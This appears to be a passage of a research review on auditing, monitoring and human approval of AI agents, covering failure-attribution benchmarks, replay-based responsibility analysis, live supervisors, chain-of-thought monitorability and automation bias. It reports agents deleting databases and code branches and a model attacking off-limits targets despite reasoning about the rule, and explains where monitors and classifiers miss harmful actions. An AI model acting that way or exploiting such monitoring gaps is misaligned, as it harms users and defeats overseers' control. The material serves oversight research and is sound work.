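Many companies have only ordinary logs, written to help engineers fix bugs. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests whether a program can read such a log and find what went wrong. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked the agent at fault and the decisive step in each run, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026) reports that the best of the original methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that finding the agent is easier because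 one agent may act many times in a run. A program can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step drew on, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Over the whole benchmark, it found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of runs and the right step in 52.7 per cent.

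Much of this improvement comes from the method rather than from newer models. When the same model read the whole log at once, it found the right step only 17.9 per cent of the time, but it came within three steps in 68.5 per cent of runs, compared with 71.7 per cent for DeFA. Reading the whole log can often lead an investigator to the right part of it, and tracing the flow of information helps to find the exact step.

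The highest scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a larger successor, adds one error to a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. The labels are reliable because the researchers know which error they added. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on such runs to rank the steps by how likely each was to be the decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) had a model check whether each agent faithfully used the information it received.

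| Method | Failures | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Natural, Who&When | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural, Who&When | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural, TraceElephant | Not tested | 27.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | Planted, 300 runs | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| Duan and colleagues | Planted, 6,257 runs | 85.1 | 90.9 |

(The figures for Guo and colleagues combine their results for the benchmark's two subsets.)

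Planted errors may be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to understanding the failure. RecordRoute still found 86.8 per cent of them after its developers masked the content words in the log. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one agent system, the planted step was the only one whose text differed from a copy elsewhere in the log, which revealed the answer. An investigator of a real accident would never have such clues, and Guo and colleagues removed them before their own tests. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, RecordRoute found the right step 49.0 per cent of the time, about the same as a rule that always picks the last step (49.4 per cent).

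Long logs make the task harder and take more tokens to process. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report in *CoLFA* that Who&When's automatically generated runs average 8.7 steps and its hand-built ones 51.6. BLADE found the right step in 54.0 per cent of the automatically generated runs and 31.0 per cent of the hand-built ones, although the two groups also use different agent systems. Luo and colleagues work backwards from the final result and give the model only the connected steps in full. On two benchmarks, one with runs that average 156 steps, their method used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method and was slightly more accurate.

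These programs are already useful to engineers. RecordRoute's top three candidates included the faulty step in 77.8 per cent of 126 natural failures from Who&When, which the CatchBench benchmark reuses. An engineer can check three steps quickly, but a company that wants to make a supplier pay for the deleted accounts needs better evidence than three candidate steps.

### Why reading is not enough

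Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can establish the cause of a failure just by reading a finished log, because a cause can look the same as something that merely happened alongside the failure. In their example, from a collection of attacks on agents, 84.6 per cent of the classified test tasks used responses from online services to reach the agent, as did 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks they could classify. The second figure alone would make this route look especially dangerous, but the two together are about what one would expect if the route made no difference.

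One proposed test is to stop a run partway, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. An auditor could test the deletion this way by rerunning it with a different forecast, but would first have to restore both the agent and the database to their states just before the choice.

### Audita, step by step

Du and Chen combine reruns of this kind with a protected record. They designed Audita mainly for fleets of robots under the command of AI models, but it also works for software agents:

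1. Each agent signs every message it sends. The message lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it should have.
2. A recorder seals the messages in batches. It calculates one hash for each batch and links it to the previous batch. The operator, the suppliers, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same hash, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed.
3. After an incident, an investigator defines the harm, such as the loss of an account with an open claim. Audita follows the citations back from the harm, sets aside messages with invalid signatures and lists any that are missing.
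4. Audita checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the harm. It drops commands that changed nothing.
5. It looks for the smallest sets of commands and omissions whose removal would have prevented the harm. If a set has *x* members and the test holds *w* other facts fixed, each member receives a degree of causal responsibility of 1/(*x* + *w*). A party's overall degree is the highest that any of its actions or omissions receives.
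6. It reruns the incident without the supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a margin chosen in advance.

The final report follows the structure of negligence law. For each party, it states which duties applied, whether the party breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was.

### Two requests for one deletion

Suppose an overnight job deletes any account in the company's database that has at least one deletion request. A storage agent asks to delete a customer's account because nobody has logged in for two years. A privacy agent asks to delete it because the company's retention period has ended. Both requests are pending when the job runs, so it deletes the account and the customer's claim with it.

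Removing only the storage agent's request or only the privacy agent's request would not save the account, so testing one request at a time would clear both agents. Removing both would save it. The smallest set of requests whose removal saves the account therefore has two members. No other facts need to be held fixed, so each agent's degree is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2.

The result changes if the database rejected the privacy agent's request because the agent lacked permission. That request had no effect, so the privacy agent's degree is 0 and the storage agent's is 1. Audita can still report that the privacy agent broke a rule by sending the request.

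Now suppose both requests went through, but a supervisor who had a duty to place a hold on accounts with open claims forgot to do so. The hold alone would have saved the account, so the supervisor's degree is 1, while each agent's remains 1/2. The total is 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1, but Audita's degrees measure how much difference each party's conduct made. They are not shares and do not determine how the company should divide the compensation.

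If somebody deletes the privacy agent's request from the record, Audita can no longer rule out that the storage agent acted alone. It reports the storage agent's degree as a range from 1/2 to 1 and flags the missing message.

### Tests on maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of agents solving school maths problems. The group had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. It worked on three sets of 480 cases, some with planted errors. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator had a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the wrong answer. A method that attributes each failure to a single agent would have missed one of the two.

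The researchers scored each method by adding up the differences between the true and reported degrees of responsibility. A language model that read the log had an average error of 0.589, while Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. Shapley values, which average a party's contribution over many combinations of parties, had an error of 0.223, but beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111 when the agents ran on the smallest model. The comparison favours Audita because the researchers calculated the true degrees using the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies, and because the language model had to choose a single culprit.

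They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident reports. Audita calculated every degree correctly in five types of accident, with 300 cases of each. This shows that the program carries out its method correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real factory. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". An innocent supplier would therefore have good reason to object if an investigator relied on a language model to read the log.

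When the researchers forged messages and Audita used an unsigned copy of the log, it blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. With the signed log, it rejected every forgery and its verdict did not change.

Signatures do not stop a dishonest insider with a valid key. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged events so that a party that had followed every rule became a real cause of the harm. Audita assigned that party the maximum causal degree each time but never found it at fault, because that party had breached no duty. Audita also identified the attacker in every incident.

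Most of these advantages disappear when nobody can rerun the incident. On Who&When, which contains only finished logs, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8 per cent of runs and the right step in 32.1 per cent. Language models that read the same logs scored 41 to 51 per cent for the agent and 26 to 34 per cent for the step.

### When a replay is not exact

Audita's replays are exact only if the company keeps the same model weights, uses software that always gives the same output for the same input, and fixes the random numbers in the environment. It also has to run one replay at a time, because a server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can change the model's output.

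Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a replay can differ from the original run. They took snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They then restored five copies of each snapshot with the same random seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20 per cent. This happened because the snapshots did not store how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed all the differences. An auditor would have missed the problem by comparing only the copies with one another, or by checking only the final results, which never changed.

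A company that rents a model over the internet often cannot control these details. It can still run the incident many times with and without the supposed cause, and compare how often the harm occurs. With *n* runs of each version, Audita requires the harm rate to fall by at least

*δ* + 2√(ln(4/*α*)/(2*n*)),

where *δ* is the smallest fall that matters and *α* is the accepted chance of reporting a false cause. For *α* = 0.05 and 100 runs of each version, the second term is about 0.30. For 1,000 runs it is about 0.09.

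The same calculation could test whether a forecast influenced an agent. Suppose the agent deletes the accounts in 90 of 100 runs with the original forecast and in 35 of 100 with a warning. The fall of 55 percentage points is well above 30, so the auditor has good evidence that the forecast mattered. If deletions fell only from 90 to 75, the auditor would need more runs. The results would also describe the model the auditor used, which may differ from the version that made the original decision.

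A replay cannot include influences that were never recorded. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, 15.7 per cent of the responsibility became invisible. In 1,200 trials, Audita never assigned anyone too much responsibility, but it missed some of those involved. If a manager told the employee by telephone to ignore the agent's warnings, Audita could not detect that instruction.

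### What a simulation log adds

Audita already requires each command to include its intended effect, and a stored forecast describes that effect in more detail. Suppose the forecast was that deleting 200 listed accounts would cause no customer to lose a claim, but three customers did. If the command deleted exactly those accounts, the investigator can look for the fault in the forecast or its data rather than in how the database carried out the command.

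The log may also help investigators tell a simulator's mistake from an agent's. If the simulator warned of open claims and the agent treated the warning as approval, the agent misused correct information. BLADE checks for this kind of error whenever one step uses information from another. In planted failures from one agent system, it flagged 70 per cent of the uses it checked at the decisive step, and no more than 5 per cent at any of the four preceding decisions. Natural failures were much harder. In Who&When, only 11.9 per cent of the decisions that BLADE flagged were the decisive step, so investigators should treat a flag as a lead.

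Rejected options are useful because every causal test needs an alternative to compare with what happened. DeFA requires judging whether the agent could feasibly have done something better at each suspicious step. If the agent's log shows that it considered archiving the accounts, the investigator can rerun the night with archiving instead of deletion. However, the log won't include the safest option if the agent never proposed it, and a stored forecast may have had no influence on the decision.

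### Causing harm and being responsible for it

Even a perfect reconstruction would not be enough for a court to decide who should pay. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the causal facts of their incidents the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. In the deletion case, the storage agent's degree would be 1/2 whether the company required agents to check for claims or only for recent logins, but the agent would be in breach only under the stricter rule. The choice of rule has to come from outside the record. Du and Chen intend Audita's findings to inform human and legal judgment, not to divide liability.

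They also prove that an auditor limited to the record faces a trade-off when honest mistakes are possible. A standard that clears everyone who followed the rules will miss some wrong decisions that caused harm. The agent that deleted the claimants' accounts may have made every required check correctly. The auditor would have to check the claims system, which the agent never consulted, to learn that the deletion was a mistake.

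Records may also omit the human decisions behind an agent's permissions. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that gradually relaxed their agents' confirmation requirements, until the agents had the powers of a high-risk system but still had the oversight of a cautious pilot project. The product team owned the model, engineers the infrastructure and the compliance department the policy, so no team could reconstruct who had authorised a disputed decision. A log that begins with the agent's first message starts too late to show this, so the company would also have to record who changed the agent's permissions, when and why.

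### The cost of keeping everything

Signed messages take up little space. In Audita's tests, each message needed 393 bytes and a complete incident needed 118 kilobytes. Winfield's robots make 216,000 forecasts an hour, and storing each one in a message of that size would take about 85 megabytes an hour. Snapshots of a database or a sandbox can be far larger, and a replay may need one from just before the disputed action.

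Working out an incident's causes can take longer than recording them. Audita took 0.9 seconds for an incident with 8 possible causes and 62 seconds for one with 14, and the time roughly doubled with each additional cause. At that rate, 20 possible causes would take more than an hour.

Privacy is harder to handle than storage. To replay the deletion, the company has to keep a copy of the accounts it was supposed to delete, including those of customers who may have asked it to erase their data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle of collecting and keeping as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction, restricted access and storing hashes in place of the data, but have not shown which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit. A hash can prove that a surviving copy of an account is genuine, but it cannot restore the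 claim status if every copy is gone. A company could limit the conflict by keeping full snapshots only for irreversible actions, and only until the deadline for disputing them has passed.

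## Tests of continuous monitoring

A monitor has to detect the few harmful actions among thousands of ordinary ones while the agent is working, early enough for somebody to stop them, whereas an auditor who replays the deletion already knows that it caused harm.

### What a monitor sees and what it can do

A monitor can read the agent's actions, the results its tools return, the reasoning it writes before acting, and any stored forecasts. In the deletion case, the monitor would see a bulk deletion in the actions and the number of accounts removed in the tool results. The written reasoning might show whether the agent had thought about open claims, and the forecast would show that it expected no paying customer to lose service. None of these records would include the claims themselves, but a monitor might still notice that the agent had not checked for any.

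A monitor that finds something suspicious can alert a person, pause the agent until someone decides, replace the action or stop the run. Some monitors can also send the agent back to an earlier step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a method that returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This rescued 45 per cent of failures, compared with 16 per cent for a control that only resampled the agent's output. It required about one extra model call per run.

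A monitor can prevent more harm if the agent has to wait for it before acting. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The monitor can stop the conversation, but the guide warns that an action may have finished by then. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds, whereas a gate would have made it wait for a check first.

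### A supervisor with one chance to intervene

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested supervisors that make an agent wait only before irreversible actions. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents work out compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the results to the cent. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task is complete, a second AI model, the supervisor, reads the run so far and either approves the action or replaces it. The supervisor can replace only one action per run, cannot send the agent advice, and does not know whether the run will fail.

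Replay shows whether the replacement helped. The software restores the exact state before the action, carries out the replacement and lets the agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original. Subtracting the original's rate accounts for cases where the agent would have recovered unaided. When the researchers restarted failed runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

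An intervention can also make the outcome worse. In one failed run, the agent paid a customer several refunds and then sent an incomplete email. Thirteen models later diagnosed the failure. Seven of them rewrote the email, and all five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one in five from the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, although three in five had succeeded with the original refund.

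The live test used 87 runs, 62 of them heading for failure and 25 for success. Four of the five supervisors also diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards. In that test, they knew each run had failed and could correct any step. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

| Model | Repair afterwards | Repair live | Net live score | False alarms in 25 good runs |
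|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | +29.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | +27.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +21.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | +19.7 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | +18.1 | 3 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they rarely missed a failing run. They were worse at choosing a correction that worked. Their false alarms did no harm on average, because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

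Live supervision should be harder than diagnosis because the supervisor cannot see how the run ends. Three of the four models scored lower live, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop of 14.5 points is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. When it diagnosed the failures afterwards, it placed the correction where the mistake occurred. A company should therefore not choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

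The 13 models that diagnosed failures afterwards scored between +32.3 and +51.3, and no two scores differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. The two best live supervisors wrote the most at each check, roughly 59,000 and 79,000 tokens per run, compared with under 9,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The agents in these tests were small models that made unintentional mistakes in one simulated shop. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent, which completed 92 per cent of the delivery tasks on its first attempt, they found no failures consistent enough to use. How well the supervisors would oversee the strongest agents is still unknown.

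### Whether written reasoning reveals what an agent will do

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a monitor could reliably catch serious misconduct by reading this reasoning if the most dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning and models keep reasoning in ordinary language. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, calls reasoning monitorable if it lets a monitor predict a chosen property of the agent's behaviour. The reasoning does not have to be complete. For example, if an agent multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

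In one test, researchers add a hint to a task, and a second model, the monitor, judges whether the hint influenced the agent's answer. In others, the monitor judges which steps the agent took or whether it cheated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better on these tests than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing.

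The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, revealed less to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter or empty reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when the two models reasoned at similar length. The gap remained in two tests because a change to the task shifted Astra's choices while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally still did worse with Astra.

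The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra also needs written reasoning less. Without written reasoning, it could solve competition maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. In the institute's simulated security exercises, Astra often considered in its reasoning which targets were off limits and then attacked them anyway, so a monitor should not treat a mention of a rule as a sign that the agent will follow it.

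Monitors also need access to the reasoning itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning and final answers of open-weight models given misleading hints. It reports that a monitor limited to the answers would miss 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8 per cent of the cases where a hint had an effect, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

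Reading the agent's reasoning would have given little warning of the deletion. The agent did not know about the open claims, so even a complete and truthful account of its reasoning would have looked harmless. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that highly destructive behaviour can often be detected from actions alone, and that reasoning helps more with subtle misconduct that resembles an honest mistake. In the deletion case, the agent's reasoning could help show that the mistake was honest.

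### What would make reasoning less informative

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identifies five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought. The model must need to reason in text, people must be able to read the text, and it must reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than it would from actions alone.

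New designs could break the first condition by letting models reason in internal numbers instead of words. A model's written reasoning may also drift into a shorthand that people cannot follow. Or a model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it, which can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone. If developers penalise a model during training for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down without changing its behaviour. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning.

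Changing a model's design does not always make it harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding conventional Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether people can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step the answer needed, as an early warning of declining monitorability. Developers do not yet measure these things in comparable ways. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some but not all of them. Disclosure may not be enough to preserve monitorability, since OpenAI disclosed a decline in Astra's monitorability and still released it.

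### Ten thousand false alarms

In ReplayRCA, 62 of the 87 runs (71 per cent) were heading for failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened in 61 of those 62 and in one of the other 25, so 98 per cent of its interventions were in runs that needed help. If only one run in 1,000 were heading for failure and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 2 per cent of its interventions would be in runs that needed help.

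The general formula for the share of alerts that are genuine is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million actions would include 100 harmful ones. The monitor would raise 90 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in 112 would be genuine. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

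Measured rates give similar results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. The company's incident log includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the classifier, which has a quick first check and a fuller second one. The table applies the rates from those tests to the same million actions.

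| Monitor | Harmful actions missed | False alarm rate | Genuine alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 93 | About 85,000 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | About 4,000 |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alerts but misses ten more harmful actions. The estimate of 17 per cent comes from 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The rate also depends on the type of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately similar permitted and forbidden targets, in which the automatic mode failed to block 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic has since made the mode the default on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

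### Ranking alerts by forecast harm

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) concludes that when failures are rare, a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace it. OpenAI's monitor already grades alerts by severity from 0 to 4. In a test on 54,218 coding tasks with simulated tools, it flagged Astra's conduct at level 1 or 2 in about 7,400 tasks and at level 3 in only 34. Level 3 includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user.

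A forecast could improve the ranking by estimating the damage an action would do. Suppose a simulator marks 80 per cent of the genuine alerts in the illustrative example as severe, but only 4 per cent of the false ones. Reviewers who read only the alerts marked severe would have 472 to check, of which 72 would be genuine. If they picked 472 alerts at random, they would find about four genuine ones.

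The benefit shrinks if the simulator has the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose half of the 90 genuine alerts concern harm that the simulator cannot foresee, such as the loss of claims in another system, and it marks these as severe no more often than false alerts. Reviewers would find about 38 harmful actions instead of 72. The other 52 would be among some 9,650 low-ranked alerts that nobody reads. If the company checked a random 300 of those alerts, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of the harmful actions and discovering the blind spot. The company could also rank permanent deletions highly whatever the simulator forecasts.

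ReplayRCA gives some reason to think that supervisors can overcome such blind spots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the second-best live supervisor even though it had been the agent in 41 of the 62 failures. A supervisor also does not need the missing information if it can tell that the agent has not looked for it. In 17 failures, the agent never opened an image that it needed. Two models that could not read images repaired the image tasks about as well as the average model. Canale and Soulis suggest that this is because a good correction often just made the agent open the image. Similarly, a supervisor without access to the claims system could have told the agent to check it before deleting anything. But there were five failures that none of the 13 models could repair, perhaps because some runs contained several separate mistakes.

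### The duty that comes with an alert

An alert is harder to overlook than a stored forecast because it goes to a particular person or team, sometimes in time for them to stop the agent. A company can therefore require them to respond to it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out such a duty for the company's own research. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A team that neither rules out a breach in that time nor pauses the activity has therefore failed in its duty, even if no harm follows. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

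Few companies could afford to apply this rule to every alert. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,089 alerts in the example would take about 5,000 hours. If an employee missed a genuine alert, the managers who set the alarm threshold and decided how many people would read the alerts would be more accountable than the employee, as with unread forecasts.

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models bear much of the responsibility for monitoring them. When the monitor stops a request, OpenAI tells the company to halt further actions in that conversation, preserve the records, and have the user or operator compare what the agent did with what they wanted. Companies have to set up alert delivery themselves, and requests sent through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface don't get this monitoring. An alert may give no reason, and OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.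 A company that keeps no records of its own may therefore be able to show that it received an alert, but not how it responded.

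## Studies of the people who approve and answer for agents

An alert or a forecast can prevent a bad deletion only if the person who receives it recognises the danger and stops the agent. In experiments, people often approve harmful actions even when they have the information and the power to refuse them.

### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plan before it runs. The study recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed results from 248 of them after exclusions. Each participant was given six everyday tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed, and participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Depending on their group, they could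 edit the plan, correct the agent's actions as it worked, do both or do neither.

| Task | Agent's plan | Judged the plan correctly, by group (%) | Right result, no user involvement (%) | Right result, users could edit and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21 | 78 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10 | 44 | 52 |
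| Alarm | Sound | 80–97 | 95 | 82 |
| Flights | Sound | 82–90 | 98 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85 | 6 | 22 |

Participants trusted most plans, whether good or bad. On average, they judged 50 per cent of the plans correctly, the same score they would have got by trusting all six. Being able to edit the plans did not improve their judgement.

The currency task is the clearest failure. The user wanted to make two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed the task with this plan, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it. They had to remember a rule from the tutorial to spot the flaw. The credit card figures are harder to interpret because He and colleagues counted everyone who trusted the plan as mistaken, even though the agent usually completed that task despite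 the plan's flaw.

Editing often made sound plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate was 75 per cent for people who could only edit the plan and 95 per cent for those who could not intervene. Correcting the agent as it worked helped with the trip to Japan, because the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught that error, but a forecast of the specific booking might have. Today's models plan much better than GPT-3.5, but their remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

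Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Someone reviewing the deletion of inactive accounts could similarly check the number of accounts and their last login dates but not look for open claims.

### How people approve actions at work

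Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The company sees this as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex. The gap might also exist because most single actions are safe, while a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the requests tiresome. About 62 per cent have skipped permission checks altogether or told the agent not to ask again about certain kinds of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

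People also approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often too, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

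Experienced users may have moved from checking every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, which could be a sensible way to supervise it. But if automatically approved turns contain more actions, these users may be interrupting less often per action. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. This usage data records clicks but does not show whether anyone read a request or understood what would happen.

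Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, provide independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61 per cent) as among other developers (67 per cent). It was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

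Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by reviewing their work more closely or adding safeguards. Only 20 per cent of respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most would have had few records to consult after an accident. The survey relies on what developers say they do, and its volunteers may not be typical. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers did little real-time monitoring. They did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it.

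*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A forecast of the effects could have helped users who saw these requests, but it could have helped users who had turned requests off only if an automatic check acted on it.

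### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people who oversee AI systems tend to show automation bias. They may follow a machine's bad advice, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Approval fatigue, in which tired reviewers stop reading the requests, is a different problem, although the two often occur together. A reviewer with automation bias may carefully read a forecast that an action will do no harm and still believe it without checking.

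Anthropic measured how closely people read approval requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

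People added almost nothing to the classifier, which blocked all but six of the commands they refused. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were busy with a programming task, while the classifier only had to judge commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. The classifier also did much worse in the stress test that BestHub described, where permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. A person who knows which target they meant has an advantage in such cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

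Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatically approved ones. Users chose their own approval method, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to reduce automation bias. Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Companies can limit reviewers' workload and check a sample of their approvals. In the deletion case, the employee could have written down what might go wrong before reading the forecast. That might have led the employee to ask about claims, which the simulator had no data on.

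### Better previews

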